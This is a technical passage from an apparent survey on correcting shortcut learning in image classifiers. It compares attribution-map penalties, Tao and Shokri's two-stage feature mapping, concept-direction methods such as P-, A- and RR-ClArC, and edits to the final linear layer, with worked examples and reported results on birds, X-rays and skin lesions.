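Only the sum a + b affects the predictions. Suppose the model starts with a = 3 and b = 0, and the annotator marks pixel 1 as irrelevant. The penalty is λa² = 9λ, which training can reduce to zero by changing the weights to a = 0 and b = 3. This changes the input gradient from (3, 0) to (0, 3), so an attribution map would now highlight only the permitted pixel. But the model still uses the same information, and its predictions are unchanged on the training images and on any new image in which the two pixels agree.

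The two models give different answers only if one pixel changes without the other, for example if someone paints over pixel 1. The penalty would protect against that change. It would also work if the annotator marked both pixels, but the annotator would have to know about both.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are rarely equal, but they are highly redundant, as Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiment showed. Colour casts come closest to the equal-pixels case. If a scanner adds red to the whole image and the trainer marks only the background as irrelevant, the network can use the red in the lesion instead.

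With a Grad-CAM penalty, information from outside the box can also enter it, because features in the last feature map have large receptive fields. A network could detect a coloured square outside the box and represent its colour in a feature at the position of the beak. The Grad-CAM map would then lie entirely inside the box on the beak, even though the decision depended on the square.

### Attribution maps as evidence

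All of these penalties assume that an attribution map correctly shows what the network uses. Tao and Shokri doubt this, citing Adebayo and colleagues' (2018) finding that many popular maps fail basic sanity checks. That finding doesn't cover every map, so it isn't enough to dismiss every penalty. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) cites more directly relevant later work in which researchers manipulated attribution maps without changing the model's behaviour to the same extent.

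Using a map in the training objective makes this problem worse. The penalty favours weights that make the map look good, which doesn't happen when the map is only computed after training. Changing the map may also be easier than changing how the network decides. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

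### When the two losses conflict

Tao and Shokri make a separate objection to methods that add an explanation loss to the label loss, including those of Ross, Rieger, Schramowski and their colleagues. At each step, training changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{expl}}\big)$$

where η is the step size. If the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel, and the weights may settle at a poor compromise.

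A single weight can show how this happens. Suppose a cue equals +1 for every grosbeak and −1 for every bunting, and the network multiplies it by a weight a. As a grows from zero, the label loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵃ), falls and a penalty of λa² rises. With λ = 0.1, their sum is smallest at about a = 1.18, where the network still classifies every bird by the cue, with 76% confidence. A larger λ makes the weight smaller but never zero. The conflict eases only if the network finds another feature that classifies the birds well, because the cue then barely reduces the label loss.

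Tao and Shokri argue that this conflict exists, but they don't measure the angle between the gradients. The input-gradient penalty did perform poorly in their experiments. They trained networks to tell whether a triangle points up or down, and tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. With 50 training images, the average accuracy of 30 networks was 71.3% with labels alone and 59.6% with the penalty. In another test with 50 training images, the penalty raised accuracy from 58.7% to 61.6%. The penalty was a baseline for their own method, so they may have had less reason to tune it well. Its poor results could also have causes other than conflicting gradients.

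### Better maps on chest X-rays

Faruqui and Dubey trained four networks on a collection of 15,000 chest X-rays with 14 kinds of abnormality. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the penalty at full strength (α = 1). The middle column gives the share of the Grad-CAM map inside the correct boxes, and the last column gives F1 over all the abnormalities together.

| Network | Share of map inside boxes | F1 |
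|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The maps changed a lot, but the classifications changed little. For EfficientNet-B1, even the weakest penalty, α = 0.1, raised the share inside the boxes to 0.553. Faruqui and Dubey ran each setting only once, so the small differences in F1 could be due to chance. Each network's F1 also varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 between penalty strengths.

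This doesn't prove that the networks kept using the same evidence. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a network that had stopped using a shortcut might have scored no better. On the other hand, Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to measure the improvement, and they note that better agreement with the boxes doesn't establish that the maps show what caused the predictions.

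In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested networks on X-rays in which the shortcut from training was reversed. In one task, a ResNet-18 had to recognise enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test 90% came from the other. In a second task, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

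They tried the penalty of Ross and colleagues and GradMask, which avoids the factor (1 − 2p) by penalising the gradient of the difference between the logits. For comparison, they trained another network on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. Overlap here means the area shared by the mask and the highest-ranked pixels, divided by the area that either of them covers.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
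|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

An AUC of 0.20 is much worse than guessing, because the direction of the beam now pointed to the wrong answer. GradMask brought this up to 0.49 and produced the best maps, so it probably reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut, but the resulting classifier was still no better than a coin toss. Shuffling gave a higher AUC in both tasks even though its maps agreed less with the masks than those of the labels-only network. Its results varied a lot between runs, however. (A penalty on features instead of pixels reached 0.68 for pneumonia, also without improving the overlap.)

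Maps and accuracy improved together on Viviano and colleagues' artificial images, where the shortcut was a separate shape in a corner, but they found no such relationship in the X-rays. They suggest that a filter learned from the permitted region can also respond to similar patterns outside it, and that the permitted region may contain misleading cues too. They also caution that they used fairly small datasets and very strong shifts, so their results don't show that good maps and good generalisation are unrelated everywhere.

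### Testing against known shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues separated the effect on maps from the effect on behaviour more carefully, by building images in which they controlled every cue. They pasted small pictures of clothing, in ten classes, onto photographic backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The network had to name the item of clothing. They then added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner
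- a type of background that goes with the class
- a colour cast over the whole image

Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with four additions to the label loss, each using the outline of the clothing as its mask. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and in one of the test sets it was random.

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
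| Sufficiency | trains the network to classify a copy of the image that shows only the object on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | penalises confident answers on a copy with the object covered |
| Invariance | penalises the share of the attribution map outside the object |
| Alignment | penalises differences in shape between the attribution map and the mask |

With ξ for the attribution map, scaled to add up to one, and M for the mask, the two attribution penalties are

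$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_{i} \xi_i\,(1 - M_i), \qquad L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \xi_i M_i}{\lVert \xi \rVert\,\lVert M \rVert}$$

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the mask to make additional training images, much like the masked training data in the previous section. They don't use attribution maps.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured four outcomes. *Robustness* is accuracy on test images with random shortcuts. *Reliance* compares accuracy on images that show only the object with accuracy on images that show only the shortcut. *Plausibility* is how well the attribution map agrees with the mask, measured chiefly by the share of attribution that falls on the object. *Fidelity* is how well the map predicts the network's behaviour when pixels are replaced in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, the answer changes early when the top-ranked pixels are replaced first and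 late when the bottom-ranked pixels are replaced first.

The additional training images raised accuracy under random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6 points on average, although they increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points. Even the figure of 1.6 may be generous, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each addition by its accuracy on the same random-shortcut test. (That choice favours all the methods, including the additional images.)

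The gains depended on the shortcut. Sufficiency worked best for the coloured square and for strongly misleading backgrounds, because a copy that shows only the object contains neither. It worked less well for the colour cast, which remains on the object. Invariance and alignment compared better with sufficiency there, but their gains were still small and inconsistent, as expected if a network can detect the cast from the permitted pixels. None of the additions helped much when the shortcut was weak or absent.

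Sufficiency also caused the largest shift in the ResNet-18's reliance from the shortcut to the object. The test of reliance partly favours sufficiency, which trains on the same kind of object-only images. This bias doesn't affect sufficiency's gains in robustness, which Dembinsky and colleagues measured on complete images.

The penalties used input gradients during training, and afterwards Dembinsky and colleagues examined each network with six kinds of attribution map. The three based on gradients clearly moved towards the object. Maps made by covering parts of the image and recording the change in the output moved less, and less consistently. If the networks had stopped using the rest of the image, we would expect both kinds of map to show it.

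Sufficiency often lowered fidelity in the ResNet-18, even where it improved both accuracy and reliance on the object. A network that depends on a coloured square can have a very faithful map, since the map only has to highlight the square. In the ResNet-18 trained with the most reliable square, combining all four additions improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility but lowered the maps' fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training had moved the maps further towards the object than it had moved the network's behaviour. However, the fidelity test replaces pixels with an average colour, which can cause missingness bias.

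## Does guidance work better when it acts inside the network?

A pixel penalty affects the features only indirectly, through input gradients that differ from one photograph to the next. A trainer can also apply the same knowledge to the features directly, by giving them a target or by marking a combination of them that the network should ignore. This doesn't require anyone to know what individual features mean. A person supplies boxes, or yes-or-no answers about example images, and a computer works out the target or the combination from the network's features.

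### The features of the box as a target

Tao and Shokri reason that if the box on the beak is enough to tell a grosbeak from a bunting, the features computed from the box alone should be enough too. They therefore train the network to make its features for the whole photograph resemble those for the box.

To do this, they insert an extra linear layer, the *mapping layer* m, between the feature extractor φ and the head. It takes in the features and puts out the same number of new ones, each a weighted sum of the old ones. Training then alternates between two stages:

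1. The network classifies the whole image x, and the usual loss on the label updates all the weights in the extractor, the mapping layer and the head.
2. The computer blacks out everything outside the box, which gives a masked image x′. The extractor processes both images, and a second loss measures how far the mapped features of x are from the features of x′. This loss updates only the mapping layer.

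The second loss first applies the softmax, so that each list of features becomes a list of positive numbers that sum to one. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists, which is zero when they are equal:

$$p = \text{softmax}(\varphi(x')), \qquad q = \text{softmax}(m(\varphi(x))), \qquad L_{\text{feat}} = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose the extractor has only two features, one for heavy beaks and one for wing bars. A photograph of a grosbeak gives (2, 2), and the box on its beak gives (2, 0). If the mapping layer initially passes both features on unchanged, then q = (0.5, 0.5), p = (0.88, 0.12) and the loss is 0.33. A mapping layer that keeps the first feature and multiplies the second by zero reduces the loss to zero. Because the layer uses the same weights for every image, it then suppresses the wing-bar feature in all photographs, wherever the wing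 is, which deleting a fixed set of pixels can't do.

However, the first stage also trains the mapping layer, and wing bars help predict the label, so the next round may strengthen the wing-bar feature again. Tao and Shokri separate the stages to keep the two losses from conflicting. This protects the extractor, which the second loss never changes, but it protects the mapping layer less, because alternating small steps on two losses is almost the same as taking one step on their sum. In their comparison, the two stages reached 86.0% accuracy with 60 bird photographs and joint training reached 77.2%, but with 50 drawings of triangles joint training did about as well (84.8% against 83.9%).

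The masked image also passes through the ordinary extractor, so the target can contain features that the mask created. In the four-pixel network, the image (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0) contains no bar and z = 0. If the hint marks only pixel 3, the masked image is (0, 0, 0.9, 0) and z = 0.8. In a larger network containing this feature, the second stage would train the mapping layer to produce the bar feature for the original image, even though it has no bar. The size of the box could also be a clue to the label if annotators drew tightly around the beaks. Tao and Shokri don't measure how much of the target comes from the mask.

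### What the two stages achieved

The clearest test of whether a network had learned the intended reason used simple drawings of foxes and cats. Both animals have a rectangular body, but the fox has a triangular head and the cat a round one. The hint marked the tip of the triangle or part of the circle's edge. Tao and Shokri trained networks on these drawings, then removed the bodies for the test, so the networks had to tell triangles from circles. The table shows the average accuracy of 30 networks; guessing would give 50%.

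| Training drawings | Labels only | Input-gradient penalty | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, balanced | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 500, balanced | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000, balanced | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 1,000, nine cats to each fox | 83.4% | 82.4% | 82.5% |

With 50 drawings, the hints raised accuracy by 18.5 percentage points. The advantage shrank as the balanced training set grew, and with 1,000 imbalanced drawings there was none. So the method helps most when there are too few examples to determine the right rule from labels alone. Hints may also save money, because on ordinary test drawings of foxes and cats, 50 examples with hints gave 75.0% accuracy, about the same as 500 with labels only. At the prices Tao and Shokri quote, 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box, the 50 examples with hints cost $2.40 and the 500 without hints cost $6.

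With 60 training photographs of birds, accuracy was 68.4% with labels only, 74.9% with the input-gradient penalty and 86.0% with the two-stage method. When Tao and Shokri added the red and green squares to the training photographs, accuracy on clean photographs was 69.8%, 73.3% and 87.8%. The squares hardly affected any of the methods, so the experiment shows that hints help but not that they remove a shortcut.

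The drawings test that better, because the shortcut reduced accuracy substantially there. Tao and Shokri put a square in the top left corner for foxes and the top right for cats. With 1,000 training drawings, the squares reduced accuracy on clean drawings from 83.7% to 60.1% with labels only, and from 90.3% to 72.8% with the two-stage training. The hints helped a good deal, but accuracy still fell by more than 17 points even though the square was well outside the box. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that they can't make a network use only the right reasons.

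The comparison may somewhat overstate their method's advantage. They tried three learning rates (step sizes) for each stage and kept the best pair, whereas the networks trained on the drawings with labels alone used a rate of 0.01. For balanced drawings without a shortcut, their method ended up with 0.001. With 50 drawings of foxes and cats, the accuracy of the labels-only networks had a standard deviation of 12 points, against 3 for the networks trained in two stages, so some of the labels-only networks may have failed to train. All the networks were also tiny, with two or three convolutional layers, so it is hard to tell how the method would do on a ResNet-50.

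### Directions that stand for a concept

A box doesn't help when nobody can outline the cue, as with a scanner's colour cast. For such cues, researchers use a *concept direction*, also called a concept activation vector. It is a list of numbers v, one for each feature in a chosen layer, that describes how the features change when the concept is present. If only one of the numbers isn't zero, the direction is a single feature. Estimating v requires a person to sort some images by whether the concept is present, which takes one yes-or-no answer per image instead of a mask.

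The usual method, which dates to work by Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and others in 2018, is to train a linear classifier to separate the features of the two groups and use its weights as the direction. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) warn in *From Hope to Safety* that these weights can point the wrong way, because the direction that best separates two groups isn't always the one that leads from one group to the other.

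Two features are enough to see why. Let c be 1 if a photograph has a timestamp and 0 if it doesn't, let n be the photograph's general brightness, and suppose that

$$z_1 = c + 2n, \qquad z_2 = n$$

Adding a timestamp raises z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). But a classifier that uses only z₁ will confuse timestamps with bright photographs. Subtracting the brightness fixes this, since z₁ − 2z₂ = c exactly, and gives the weights (1, −2). These weights detect timestamps perfectly, but their cosine with the true direction is only 0.45, where 1 would mean the two point the same way.

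The error matters when someone uses the direction to correct a network. Suppose the logit is $2z_1 + z_2$. Adding an actual timestamp raises it by 2, but moving the features along (1, −2) changes it by 2 − 2 = 0, which makes the network appear to ignore timestamps.

Dreyer and colleagues therefore use a different estimate, which they call the signal direction. With $t$ equal to 1 for images that have the concept and 0 for the others, and bars for averages, it is

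$$v = \sum_{x} \big(z(x) - \bar z\big)\,(t - \bar t)$$

Apart from its length, this is the average feature list of the images with the concept minus the average of those without it. In the example it gives (1, 0), provided photographs with timestamps are on average no brighter than the rest. If they are brighter, the direction also includes brightness. To limit this mixing, Dreyer and colleagues compared images with and without the cue within one class.

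They had added some of the cues themselves, so they could check the estimates. They computed an image's features before and after adding a cue, then measured the cosine between the average change and the estimated direction. In VGG-16, a convolutional network with sixteen layers of weights, the cosine was over 0.9 for the signal direction and under 0.6 for the directions from separating classifiers. The match was worse for individual images, partly because a black timestamp on a dark background hardly changes the features. For timestamps, maps of where each direction responded in the picture looked equally good with either estimate, so a direction could be inaccurate even when its map looked sensible.

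### Three ways to use a direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use such directions to correct a trained network. Dreyer and colleagues describe two earlier methods in the family and add a third. In the formulas below, the direction v has length 1, and v · z is the amount of the concept in the features z.

*P-ClArC* (the P stands for projective) changes the features while the network is in use. It sets the amount of the concept to the average for images without it, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$:

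$$z' = z - (v\cdot z - \mu_{\text{clean}})\,v$$

This takes no further training. *A-ClArC* (augmentative) uses the same formula but sets the amount of the concept to the average for images that have it, during a short period of extra training. This is the feature-space version of pasting the same cue onto every training picture. If every image seems to carry a timestamp, the timestamp no longer helps predict the label, and the later layers can learn to ignore it.

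The third method, *RR-ClArC* (right reason), carries the penalty of Ross and colleagues over from pixels to features. If s is the network's output, the term added to the loss is

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \big(\nabla_z\, s(z)\cdot v\big)^2$$

which grows when moving the features slightly along v changes the output. The layers that compute the features stay fixed during this training, because otherwise the concept could move to a different direction.

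When only a linear head follows the chosen layer, $s = w\cdot z + b$ and the penalty is $(w\cdot v)^2$. This penalty is the same for every photograph, whereas a pixel's input gradient varies between photographs. If the penalty reaches zero, adding any amount of $v$ leaves the logit unchanged, so the network can't keep using the cue by making the logit flat at the training images and steep between them. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which is followed by several layers with ReLUs, so there the penalty again covers only small changes along $v$.

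The direction also handles duplicated information better than a mask does. In the last section's example, the annotator marked one of two equal pixels, and training moved the weight to the other. If two *features* both equal the cue, their averages both shift when the cue is present, so the direction v is proportional to (1, 1). A linear head can then satisfy the penalty only if the two weights cancel, $w_1 = -w_2$, which removes the cue from the logit. The direction includes every feature whose average the cue changes, even copies that a mask would leave out because nobody noticed and outlined them. It can still miss effects that differ from image to image and cancel out in the average.

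### Pixels and directions on the same networks

Dreyer and colleagues compared these methods with the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues, using four cues. They added three of them to training images of a single class:

- extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, where the task was to estimate the child's age group (each pixel moved 30% of the way to white)
- a hidden text in photographs of skin lesions, written into the last three of the eight bits that store each colour value, so that no value changed by more than 7 out of 255
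- a timestamp in ImageNet photographs of a fish, the tench

The fourth cue was already present in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Many of the pictures show dark-haired men in suits, so collars are correlated with dark hair. A network that classifies people as blonde or not uses the collar. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images that all contain the cue.

| Cue | No correction | Pixel penalty | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
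|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Hidden low-order bits | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% |

The uncorrected network was right 78.8% of the time on images without the added brightness, so RR-ClArC recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the brightness. It recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the timestamp and a little over half of that lost to the hidden bits.

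The first two rows do not compare pixels and features fairly. Brightness and hidden bits affect the whole picture, so the pixel mask covered all of it, including the bones and the lesions. A penalty on every pixel can only make the network less sensitive to everything. For brightness, the penalty strength chosen using the validation images was 0.05, compared with 500,000 for the collars, and the corrected network performed exactly like the uncorrected one.

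The timestamp is the fairest comparison because its mask was exact. There, RR-ClArC beat the pixel penalty by 13.0 percentage points in VGG-16, 4.9 in a ResNet-18 and 11.7 in an EfficientNet-B0 (a smaller, more recent design), with standard errors of about 0.7 for each VGG-16 result. For collars, the advantage was only 1.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points. The VGG-16 results for collars, 91.2% and 92.6%, have standard errors of 1.7 and 1.6, so that gap may be due to chance. Nobody had drawn masks for the collars, so Dreyer and colleagues made them by using the concept direction to locate the collar in each picture. Both methods therefore depended on the same direction.

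The timestamp experiment also shows that attribution maps can be a poor guide to which correction improves accuracy more. Without a correction, 19.6% of VGG-16's map fell on the timestamp. The pixel penalty reduced this to 6.8%, the lowest share of any method, but raised accuracy by only about 6 points. P-ClArC left 15.9% of the map on the timestamp but raised accuracy by 19 points.

Dreyer and colleagues used the original penalty from 2017, which may no longer be the best pixel-based penalty. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) penalises sensitivity to the marked pixels throughout a small region around each training image, instead of only at the image itself. This should make it harder for a network to satisfy the penalty on the training images while remaining highly sensitive to those pixels in nearly identical images. The paper reports better results than earlier explanation-based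 methods on all its datasets, with annotations on only 20% of the training images. Comparing RR-ClArC with this newer version would be more informative than the comparison in the table.

RR-ClArC lengthened VGG-16's training by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty, because the gradient only has to go back as far as the chosen layer. It can also target a single class. This is useful because a timestamp should not help the network recognise a tench, but similar shapes help it recognise a digital clock. A-ClArC and P-ClArC change the features before the network has chosen a class, and in VGG-16 both lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock". The pixel penalty and RR-ClArC, applied only to the tench output, did not affect accuracy on those classes.

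### When the direction contains something useful

In the collar row, P-ClArC reduced accuracy on images with collars from 82.8% to 60.8%, and on ordinary test images from 93.7% to 56.6%, in a task with only two answers. In EfficientNet-B0, it reduced accuracy on ordinary images of skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7%. In other cases it worked about as well as RR-ClArC without any training, so the main danger is that nobody can predict which result they will get.

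Entanglement is one likely cause. Suppose feature 1 responds to sticking plasters beside a skin lesion, and feature 2 responds to reddish colours in either the plaster or the lesion. Let the direction for plasters be v = (0.6, 0.8), and let images without plasters contain 1 unit of the plaster concept on average. An image with a plaster and the features (3, 4) contains 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 units. P-ClArC subtracts 4v to bring this down to the average, which leaves (0.6, 0.8). Feature 2 therefore falls from 4 to 0.8, although some of its original value may have come from the lesion.

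A very red lesion with no plaster has features (0, 4). The formula still measures 3.2 units of "plaster" and subtracts 2.2v, which leaves (−1.32, 2.24). This false correction removes nearly half of the network's evidence about the lesion's colour. It also makes feature 1 negative, which a ReLU never does, so the later layers were not trained on such values.

RR-ClArC probably did less harm because it lets the later layers adapt. Accuracy still fell from 75.1% to 71.1% for the ResNet-18 on ordinary hand X-rays, and from 96.6% to 92.0% for the EfficientNet-B0 on ordinary celebrity photographs. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss when the cue shares a direction with related, useful concepts. A stronger penalty removes more of the cue up to a point, after which it lowers performance overall.

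Several of the same researchers applied these methods to medical images in 2025. Pahde and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on three kinds of images with added cues: skin lesions with a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, pictures from inside the digestive tract with a timestamp, and chest X-rays with extra brightness. They left the pixel penalty out of the brightness test because they considered that cue impossible to locate in the image. They report that all the methods they tried improved accuracy on images with the cues.

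Their study includes a more cautious form of P-ClArC, called *reactive*, which changes the features only when an image meets some condition, such as appearing to contain the cue. In the example above, it would leave the red lesion alone, as long as the test for plasters didn't itself mistake redness for a plaster. On digestive-tract pictures without a timestamp, the ordinary version was right 83% of the time and the reactive version 97%. The reactive version's results on all three datasets were:

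| Dataset and cue | Images without the cue | Images with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black circle | 87% | 60% |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays, brightness | 81% | 76% |

Although the black circle is a large, simple shape, it still lowered the corrected network's score by 27 points. Pahde and colleagues point out that suppressing a wrong strategy doesn't make the network learn a right one.

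Pahde and colleagues also tested how well concept directions find images that contain a cue. The score for each image is v · z, and a person inspects the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels and estimates the direction again. This process found rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. The choice of layer mattered a lot; for instance, the method could identify pacemakers in later layers but not in earlier ones. For finding images, they prefer the weights of a separating classifier, even though this estimate works badly for corrections. In the example with timestamps and brightness, (1, −2) is the better detector and (1, 0) the better description of what a timestamp does, so a trainer may need both.

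### Directions found without labels

The ClArC methods require someone to know about the cue beforehand. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) tried to find the direction automatically, without changing the network's weights. They needed held-out images with class labels, but no boxes or cue labels.

They first cut small patches from the images that the network assigned to a class and computed the patches' features. A standard procedure, non-negative matrix factorisation, then approximated each patch's feature list as a sum of ten concept vectors with weights of zero or more:

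$$z \approx u_1 w_1 + u_2 w_2 + \dots + u_{10} w_{10}, \qquad u_k \ge 0$$

To decide which of the ten concepts are shortcuts, Vitry and colleagues look at the network's mistakes. Suppose it classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. The gradient of the loss shows how the *features* would have to change to correct the answer. The researchers take a step in that direction and check which concepts have disappeared. If vegetation disappears from the false landbirds, and appears when they correct landbirds that the network classified as waterbirds, then vegetation probably caused the mistakes. The bird's shape should change less consistently, since a real landbird has a landbird's shape even when the network misclassifies it.

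Finally, they removed the suspicious concepts from each test image's features by subtracting $u_k w_k$, then rescaled the result to its original length. They tested this on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds appear on their matching background, and on blonde hair in CelebA, where the known shortcut is gender. The table shows accuracy for the worst of the four combinations (for example, waterbirds on land), with standard errors over ten runs. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

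| | Unchanged network | Suspicious concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5% | 63.8 ± 4.0% | 43.7 ± 8.5% |
| CelebA | 43.4 ± 2.5% | 53.8 ± 4.1% | 45.4 ± 17.9% |

For the birds, this is fairly good evidence that the method had found the background. Overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. On CelebA, results from the random control varied too much to show whether the choice of concepts mattered. The concepts removed there corresponded to hair shape and length, and only loosely to gender. Vitry and colleagues suggest that small patches can't capture a cue spread over a whole face, and warn that removing a concept may also remove useful features entangled with it.

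*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a simpler correction that also needs no retraining. It maps the regions that the network seems to use as a shortcut, then uses that map to weight the positions in the last feature map just before the network averages them. Overall and worst-group accuracy both improved. Weighting the feature map can't create new edges for the convolutional layers to respond to, as a grey box on the image can. But those layers have already mixed information from neighbouring regions, so reducing the weight of a corner that contained a timestamp may leave traces of it elsewhere in the feature map.

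### A comparison under harder conditions

Much of the evidence for ClArC comes from its developers, who usually had enough data to tune it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with little training data and very strong shortcuts. The validation images also contained the shortcuts, as they probably would in a hospital. The study compared both methods with Group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing group of images, and Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on a small balanced set.

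The methods based on explanations, including the ClArC ones, generally did better than the other two. The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, works through the pixels by adding counterfactual images to the training set. But it uses pixels very differently from a mask or a gradient penalty, because it changes how well the cue predicts the label in the training data, much as Xiao and colleagues did when they gave their objects random backgrounds. The study is not fully independent, since Bender helped to develop Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, and both authors work at the Technical University of Berlin, as do some of the developers of RR-ClArC.

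Delzer and Bender found two practical obstacles that affect feature-space methods as much as the others. Most of the methods need to know which images contain the cue. When they replaced the true labels for this with labels from an automatic tool that clusters attribution maps, the tool performed poorly on complex cues and on very rare exceptions to the shortcut.

The other obstacle is tuning. Dreyer and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 50 to 10¹² for RR-ClArC and chose among them using validation images. If only a handful of those images contradict the shortcut, one or two lucky answers can decide which strength looks best. Delzer and Bender found that choosing settings this way was unreliable.

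## Can the last layer's features be switched off or reweighted?

Only the linear head comes after the final features, so we can calculate exactly how changing a feature or a weight will affect the logits. If final feature 17 has the value 1.5 in a photograph and its weight for "goldfish" is 0.4, it contributes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the goldfish logit. Setting that weight to zero lowers the goldfish logit by 0.6 for this photograph and leaves the other 999 unchanged. Setting the feature to zero removes its contribution to all 1,000 logits.

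A feature's contribution to one logit can be misleading, however, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, as with the grosbeak and the bunting. Adding 1 to feature 17's weight for every class raises all the logits by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If the feature's weight for "fire engine" is 0.1, it raises the "goldfish" logit by (0.4 − 0.1) × 1.5 = 0.45 more than the "fire engine" logit.

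The shortest distance to a label change, which Yousefzadeh computes in feature space, also guarantees that no smaller change to the features can alter the label. But we can't tell from that distance what the change would mean in the picture. The head is about as easy to edit as the hospital table, except that its columns have no names and one column often mixes several things.

### A thick beak among leaves

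Suppose a network has two final features, and both respond to thick beaks and to leafy backgrounds. Let b be 1 for a thick beak and 0 for a thin one, let ℓ be 1 for a leafy background and 0 for plain sky, and let

$$z_1 = b + \ell, \qquad z_2 = 0.5\,b + \ell$$

In the training photographs, every thick-beaked bird sits among leaves and every thin-beaked bird is in front of the sky. The head therefore only ever receives the feature pairs (2, 1.5) and (0, 0). The linear rule that separates them by the widest margin is

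$$2z_1 + 1.5z_2 = 2.75\,b + 3.5\,\ell$$

with the answer "thick" above 3.125, the halfway point. It is right about every training photograph, although leaves count for more than the beak.

| Photograph | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Trained head | $z_2$ deleted | $z_1$ deleted | $2(z_1 - z_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin beak, sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thick beak, sky | 1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
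| Thin beak, leaves | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Thick beak, leaves | 2 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 |

The trained head gets both of the new combinations wrong. Deleting $z_2$ gives them the same score, so no cutoff can separate them. Deleting $z_1$ leaves the thin-beaked bird among leaves with a higher score than the thick-beaked bird in front of the sky. Whichever feature goes, the other still contains the leaves. Changing the weights does better:

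$$2(z_1 - z_2) = 2(b + \ell - 0.5\,b - \ell) = b$$

This head gives $z_2$ a negative weight, even though a thick beak raises $z_2$. Someone reading the weights might conclude that $z_2$ is evidence against a thick beak, but the negative weight is there to cancel the effect of the leaves. Entanglement can therefore make a head hard to interpret even when the head can still be corrected.

In an example with two features, a thick beak adds $a_b = (1, 0.5)$ and leaves add $a_\ell = (1, 1)$. Leaves don't affect the output of a head with weights $w$ if $w \cdot a_\ell = 0$, and the head can still detect the beak if $w \cdot a_b$ isn't zero. Weights that meet both conditions exist unless $a_b$ is a multiple of $a_\ell$ or, when there are several unwanted concepts, a linear combination of their vectors. RR-ClArC works towards the first condition with its concept direction.

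Cancelling the leaves amplifies any noise in the features. If each feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in $2(z_1 - z_2)$ is about 2.8σ. If the second feature were $0.9\,b + \ell$ instead, recovering b would take $10(z_1 - z_2)$, with noise of about 14σ. So when the beak and leaves affect the features in nearly the same way, the recovered beak signal may be too noisy to use, even though b could be recovered exactly without noise.

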